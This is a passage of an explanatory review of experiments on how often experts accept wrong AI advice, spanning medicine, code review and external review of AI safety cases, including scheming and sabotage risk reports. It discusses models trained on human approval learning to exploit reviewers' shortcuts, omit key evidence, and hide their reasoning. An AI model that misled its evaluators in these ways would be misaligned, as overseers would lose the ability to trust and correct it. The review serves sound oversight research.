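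The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, they scored 14 percentage points lower. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the effect on those cases was about twice the average effect across all cases.

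However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of help from right ones. Doctors working without AI might have scored somewhere in between.

The doctors had about twelve minutes per case and could look things up, so extreme time pressure or missing sources can't explain the result. The researchers chose the errors themselves, and no training had made those errors convincing.

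A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a safeguard on 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models' scores. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings would be of little use against errors that the three models also failed to detect.

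Explanations are a less reliable safeguard. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with doctors. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors.

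### How far experience protects radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether more experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong advice. The 27 participants assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

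| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. Their accuracy fell by 37 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 60 points for the inexperienced group. All of the radiologists could check the suggestion against the image.

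These figures probably overstate the harm that wrong suggestions do. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't compare these results with the radiologists' accuracy without AI. Some of the drop may come from losing the help of correct suggestions, or from harder images among the 12. The top group also had only five people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A real system should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40 and so do less harm overall, though radiologists might check it less.

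In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The most experienced readers seem to have ignored the false alarms, but with only 30 readings in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

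Experience may protect less well when the AI overlooks something. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. An AI's omissions can harm skilled readers' performance more because they would have found more of the missed cancers by themselves.

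Eye tracking suggests why this happens. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the AI had directed their attention elsewhere without giving any argument.

Some of this may be a response to advice in general. Roy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

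Radiologists also catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist to read a scan corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny ones and only 21% of those about benign masses. An average correction rate would hide this weakness. If a developer trained a model on such verdicts, radiologists would approve its false alarms about masses most often.

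Doctors can also read an image correctly and still make a poor decision about the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. The residents changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly.

### A pathology trial with very little harm

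One trial seems to contradict these results. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight board-certified pathologists each diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. The pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer after being right without it in only 12 of the 5,264 diagnoses made with AI (0.2%).

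This figure is low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses. In those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's error 93 times, or 77.5%. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI's error had not replaced a correct diagnosis.

The rate of harm is the product of three shares: how often the AI is wrong, how often the expert would have been right in those cases, and how often such an expert then gives in. The published counts allow a comparison with the dermatology study:

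| | Dermatology study | Pathology trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, as a share of all decisions | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Expert right without AI, as a share of those cases | 52% | at most 33% |
| Expert gave up the right answer, as a share of those cases | 35% | at least 31% |
| Harm, as a share of all decisions | 2.3% | 0.2% |

(Two of the pathology figures are limits because the counts don't show how many pathologists who resisted the AI's error had also been right without AI.)

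The tenfold difference in harm comes from the first two rows. The pathologists' AI made fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes were on cases the pathologists also got wrong on their own. The figures don't suggest that the pathologists were much better than the dermatology doctors at sticking with a right answer. Some of the 12 harmful cases may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since the two diagnoses were weeks apart.

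The relevant figure for a hospital is 0.2%, because it shows how rarely the AI made a diagnosis worse, but the 77.5% matters more for RLHF because it includes the mistakes that the pathologists shared with the AI. The pathologists accepted about 93% of the AI's right answers, so in the approval formula, a right answer was only about 15 percentage points more likely than a wrong one to be approved.

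The AI in this trial showed a predicted diagnosis with no written argument. The pathologists could examine the whole digital slide, but they spent a median of 76 seconds per case with AI, down from 95 seconds without it. Their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and repeated the task with AI estimates two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the images. In about 7% of AI consultations, experts abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice.

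Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, so the errors resulting from these reversals were larger, though the reversals were no more common. In a statistical model that treated each final estimate as a weighted average, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's first estimate. An expert who began at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would end up close to 50%. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

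### Code reviewers and the bugs they miss

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to review code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers came from the pool of people whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent around 50 minutes on each task, while Wen and colleagues' programmers, who were mostly students, had a ten-minute limit. The reviewers could run the code and consult reference manuals.

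The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, so that there were known errors to look for. They also trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to find such bugs, using RLHF on people's ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers attributed most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: people wrote shorter reviews, some lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some bugs were very hard to spot.

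No model had learned to hide these bugs. They were also harder for people to find than the natural errors that raters had previously caught, so the result may overstate how often reviewers miss a model's own mistakes.

The same paper also has some evidence about natural errors. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. They show that some answers with top marks in ChatGPT's training data were seriously flawed, but not whether training had made those flaws harder to see.

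CriticGPT also reported nonexistent problems more often than people did. People who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer nonexistent problems.

A critic's help can also narrow a reviewer's search, as the attention problems seen in mammography would suggest. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports on over 50 hours of recordings of 29 professional developers reviewing programs, with or without a review already written by a language model. Developers who started from the model's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor issues than developers working without it, but not a greater number of serious ones. An incomplete review was enough to limit where they looked, even though they had all the code and the review was not intended to mislead them.

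*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested whether reviewers check code more carefully when it is labelled as AI-written. The researchers planted faults in Python code that people had written before AI coding assistants were common, labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and tracked reviewers' eyes during sessions of up to ten minutes. The label led reviewers to spend more time on the code but not to scrutinize it differently. Because people had written all of the code, the experiment does not measure how well reviewers catch a model's own errors.

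### Scientists and psychiatrists

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists judging AI answers about papers the scientists had written themselves, which gave them unusually good access to the source. The scientists readily noticed incorrect or incomplete answers, but they overlooked some subtle fabrications and citation errors until the researchers gave them a list of 20 error types to check for.

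Expertise helped catch some errors. During earlier work on the list, a language model described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. A specialist saw that the answer got the sequence of tests wrong, while an AI developer noted only that it lacked detail. The study was qualitative and didn't measure how many errors the scientists missed. It also used an ordinary question-answering system that hadn't been trained to persuade them. Peer reviewers have a harder task, because they didn't do the work they review.

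Most of these tests depend on experts agreeing about what counts as an error, and they don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same detailed scoring guide, but their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

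In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Without an agreed gold label, researchers can't calculate a false positive rate for such replies. A model trained on one psychiatrist's approval could learn to give answers that another would consider dangerous.

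## What the experiments show about expert reviewers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for experts to catch. The closest evidence comes from studies of non-experts judging models trained this way, and of experts judging models without that training.

| Study | Judges | Time per judgment | Access to the source | AI trained on approval for the task? | Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
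|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 freelancers | 3-minute limit | Full passage | Yes | About half | 65–70% (41–47% before training) |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 students | 10-minute limit | Could run the code | Yes, with a simulated evaluator | About half | 48% (30% before training) |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | 19 people, mostly student debaters | No limit | Verified quotations | No AI involved | Half | 40% |
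| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 21 trained annotators | Three rounds | Verified quotations | No, but selected for persuasiveness | Half | At most 44% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people recruited online | About 7 minutes | None | No | 25% | 62% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology doctors | Under 2 minutes | Cited passages | No | 12.5% | At most 66% |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 pathologists | About 76 seconds | Whole slide | No | 2.3% | 77.5% |

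The last column doesn't rank these judges by skill, because some errors are harder to spot than others. The pathologists have the highest figure mainly because the AI went wrong on cases they also misdiagnosed on their own. The freelancers judged questions that a careful reader could have answered from the passage.

Figures like these are rare for experts, partly because researchers seldom report them. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare that found over 95% used accuracy as the main measure.

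### Reasons to expect experts to do better

Access to the source should help experts. Khan and colleagues cite 89% accuracy on the hardest QuALITY questions for people who had the text, compared with 78% for their own judges, who had a consultant instead. But nobody was trying to mislead the people who had the text. None of the reading studies combined the full text, unlimited time and a misleading adviser.

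Researchers have tested only modest amounts of extra time. Reviewers' judgments were still unreliable after 20 minutes of research in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, and after the 50 minutes that OpenAI's contractors spent on each coding task. An expert with several days might do much better, but none of these studies tested that.

One legal experiment suggests that experts can correct a mistaken first impression. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models write judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. At first glance, even the expert jury thought the judgments looked legally valid. On closer evaluation, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and the models often made serious citation errors, such as referring to statutes that don't exist. However, grading an exam encourages close reading,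 and nobody had trained these models to win the jury's approval.

Expert knowledge probably protects a reviewer most when it exceeds the model's. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

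A qualified expert may not know more than the model about a hard case. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that doctors without AI advice chose the optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The researchers had picked complex cases, so this rate isn't typical, but people most want a second opinion on complex cases.

Professional reviewers can also demand more evidence. Judges in consultancy experiments could question only the adviser, who often withheld the key evidence. A reviewer who can inspect the original records or talk to someone else is in a better position, but no experiment has measured how much this helps.

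Most of the non-expert studies also used an artificially high share of wrong answers. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, even a reviewer who accepts every error does limited damage. The incentive to mislead is also weaker, because a ten-point rise in the false positive rate f adds only 0.2 points of approval, compared with five points when half the answers are wrong.

But reviewers may also defer more to a model that has usually been right, as the students did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Whether experts respond the same way is unknown.

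### Reasons expertise may not be enough

Experiments show that experts use shortcuts too. Doctors usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations in favor of the AI's answer led people to accept many more wrong answers. When people saw points both for and against an answer, a smaller share of the answers they judged correct were wrong than in any other condition. It is still an inference that training on experts' approval would teach a model to exploit their shortcuts. The programming result makes this plausible, since training removed the kinds of bug that evaluators looked for first, but those evaluators were students.

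Even a reviewer who never misjudges a step can miss an error in a long technical argument if there isn't time to check every step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes a person who checks randomly chosen parts of a claim. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them is wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 50 different steps at random. The chance of checking the wrong step is 25%. Experts can improve on this by checking the steps that look weak, but that advantage would shrink if training had taught the model which steps reviewers tend to find suspicious.

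According to the same paper, a tired reviewer who makes occasional mistakes becomes more likely to reject a sound argument as the number of checks grows, because the argument has to pass every one. The paper gives conditions under which many small checks are more reliable than one reading of the whole argument, but it includes no data from human reviewers.

The models in the non-expert experiments were also far weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which helps the reviewer. But its remaining mistakes are more likely to be on questions that the reviewer also finds hard, and it may defend them more persuasively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already more persuasive than paid human persuaders when it defended wrong answers to quiz takers. None of these studies measured how experts' false positive rates change as models improve, so this step is an inference.

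Finally, reviewers who never learn whether they were right can't easily correct their habits, as the students without feedback showed. Michael and colleagues note that the feedback they gave their judges won't always be available when people use AI debate in practice. Many experts do get feedback, for instance when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis, so the worry is greatest in fields where experts learn the truth late or never.

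Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, reasoning that nobody would pay them to evaluate a useless one. However, the participants in their own study were not experts.

### What an approval is worth

A higher false positive rate makes every approval less informative, including approvals of right answers. In the notation of the approval formula, the probability that an approved answer is right is

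p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and reviewers accept 75% of the right ones. If they also accept 40% of the wrong ones, an approved answer is right 65% of the time. If they accept 65% of the wrong ones, an approved answer is right only 54% of the time. Rejections also become less informative, because the share of rejected answers that are right rises from 29% to 42%.

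The formula is simpler in terms of odds. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, however common wrong answers are. In the example, this factor drops from 1.9 to 1.15. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an approval would raise the probability that an answer is right to 94% with the first factor and 91% with the second. Most approved answers would be right in both cases, but in the second, this would be almost entirely because the model is usually right.

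The same calculation works for the studies in the table. Approval from the human-consultancy judges multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.2 (0.88/0.40), while approval from the pathologists multiplied them by only 1.2 (0.93/0.775). The pathologists' approval raised the probability that a diagnosis was right from 97.7% to about 98.1%.

### When more reviewers help

Experts can consult colleagues, which helps if the colleagues make different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge 35% of answers and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 24% of the time. But if each argument misleads either all five or none, the majority is wrong 35% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

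Data from Wen and colleagues suggest that evaluators often make the same mistakes. Evaluators' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with the programs' true correctness. If two evaluators had made independent mistakes, their verdicts on the same program would have had a correlation of about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The measured correlation was 0.63. These evaluators were students testing small programs, and specialists from different fields might share fewer mistakes.

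Adding reviewers, even independent ones, can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if it is convincing enough. If each of five reviewers has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority accepts it 76% of the time. Requiring a unanimous vote would cut this to 12%, but if each reviewer accepts 75% of right answers, only 24% of right answers would pass.

Adding AI judges might not make review more independent. Elasky and colleagues found that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70% of AI judges' errors were approvals of wrong solutions. Some of the exceptions involved strong judges that had seen only an opening argument and worked out the solution themselves. Human reviewers could also form their own view before they read the model's argument.

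### Reviewing an argument that an AI system is safe

Expert review matters a great deal when a developer must show that an AI system is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. All 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) relied on review to gain confidence in such arguments. Twelve also used "defeaters", which are arguments against the case.

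Outside experts already review documents of this kind for AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including a section on automated research in May 2026. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and colleagues describe their review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals.

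These reviewers had far more time than anyone in the experiments. Six people spent a total of about four months of full-time work on the DeepMind case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took three weeks, and METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. The three-minute reading task is therefore a poor model of these reviews.

Consultancy is a better model because the developer knows much more than the reviewers, argues for one conclusion and chooses most of the evidence. As in the 2023 and 2024 consultancy studies, an important omission may be harder to catch than a false statement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, notes that authors may wrongly assume reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. The DeepMind case, for example, didn't make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or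 across all of Google.

Reviewers of safety cases can sometimes overcome an omission by asking for more evidence. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

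That safeguard had limits. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into training. METR also hoped to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

Reviewers found other weaknesses by reading carefully. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of 16 surveyed staff believed its model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind gave no worked examples for its claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They suggested a counterexample, the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed millions of computers in 2024.

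These cases show that experts can find real flaws, but not what share of all the flaws they find. Safety cases have no gold labels, so nobody can calculate the reviewers' false positive rate. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record of use is reasonable evidence, but it wouldn't exist for an unreleased system.

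Barrett and colleagues took two precautions that should make reviewers' errors more independent. Each person read the case alone before the group discussed it, and the team set out to show that the system was unsafe. The team could see many of the main problems once it had combined everyone's notes from the first reading, and members with more relevant experience had found more of them. The timing of a review also matters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes outside reviewers as a good defense against confirmation bias but notes that they usually arrive late in a case's development.

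None of this tests a safety case written by a model trained on reviewers' approval. Human authors already revise their drafts in response to objections. METR's objections to the 2025 report fell from 23 to 12 during the review, partly because Anthropic addressed them. Revision can fix the underlying problem or only make it less visible. A model could go through thousands of such revisions against a reward model that predicts reviewers' objections, and it would earn the same reward for either kind of revision.

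### An experiment with expert reviewers

A direct test would have experts judge the output of a model trained on approval. The task needs a dependable answer key, which rules out real safety cases. Researchers could instead choose programs whose flaws they know and have models argue that each one meets its security requirements. Security professionals would then decide whether to accept each argument.

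The researchers would compare a starting model with two trained versions of it. One would be trained with a reward model that predicts experts' approval, and the other with a reward for correct conclusions and clear arguments. The second reward would address a weakness in the reading control by Wen and colleagues, where the accurate reward did not depend on the argument. To avoid the faults found in the audit, the researchers should give both the policy and the reward model the full program and confirm that the policy can still become more accurate.

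Reviewers shouldn't know which version of the model wrote an argument. Half could have an hour, and the other half a full day with the usual tools and the right to request more evidence. Several reviewers should judge each argument separately so that the researchers can measure how often they make the same mistake. Only some reviewers should learn the truth after each judgment.

The main result would be the false positive rate on programs that all three versions get wrong, alongside the share of correct conclusions that reviewers accept. The researchers should also record which flaws reviewers notice, because final decisions alone may not show this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system that rates teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They often seemed to recognize the errors but rarely revised their own ratings.

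The main obstacle is the amount of reviewer time required. The researchers would need about 173 judgments of wrong arguments per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 55%. If half the arguments are wrong, they would need about 346 reviews per version, or roughly 1,040 in total. If only a fifth are wrong, which is more realistic, the total is about 2,600. The real numbers would be higher because judgments of the same argument are not fully independent. The smaller total would take around 350 years at four months of work per review, but fewer than five working years at one day per review.

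If the model trained on approval misled reviewers more than the other two versions did, even when reviewers had a full day, the concern about RLHF would apply to experts too. If it misled them more only in the one-hour reviews, longer reviews with better access to evidence would be an effective defense, at least for arguments of that length.
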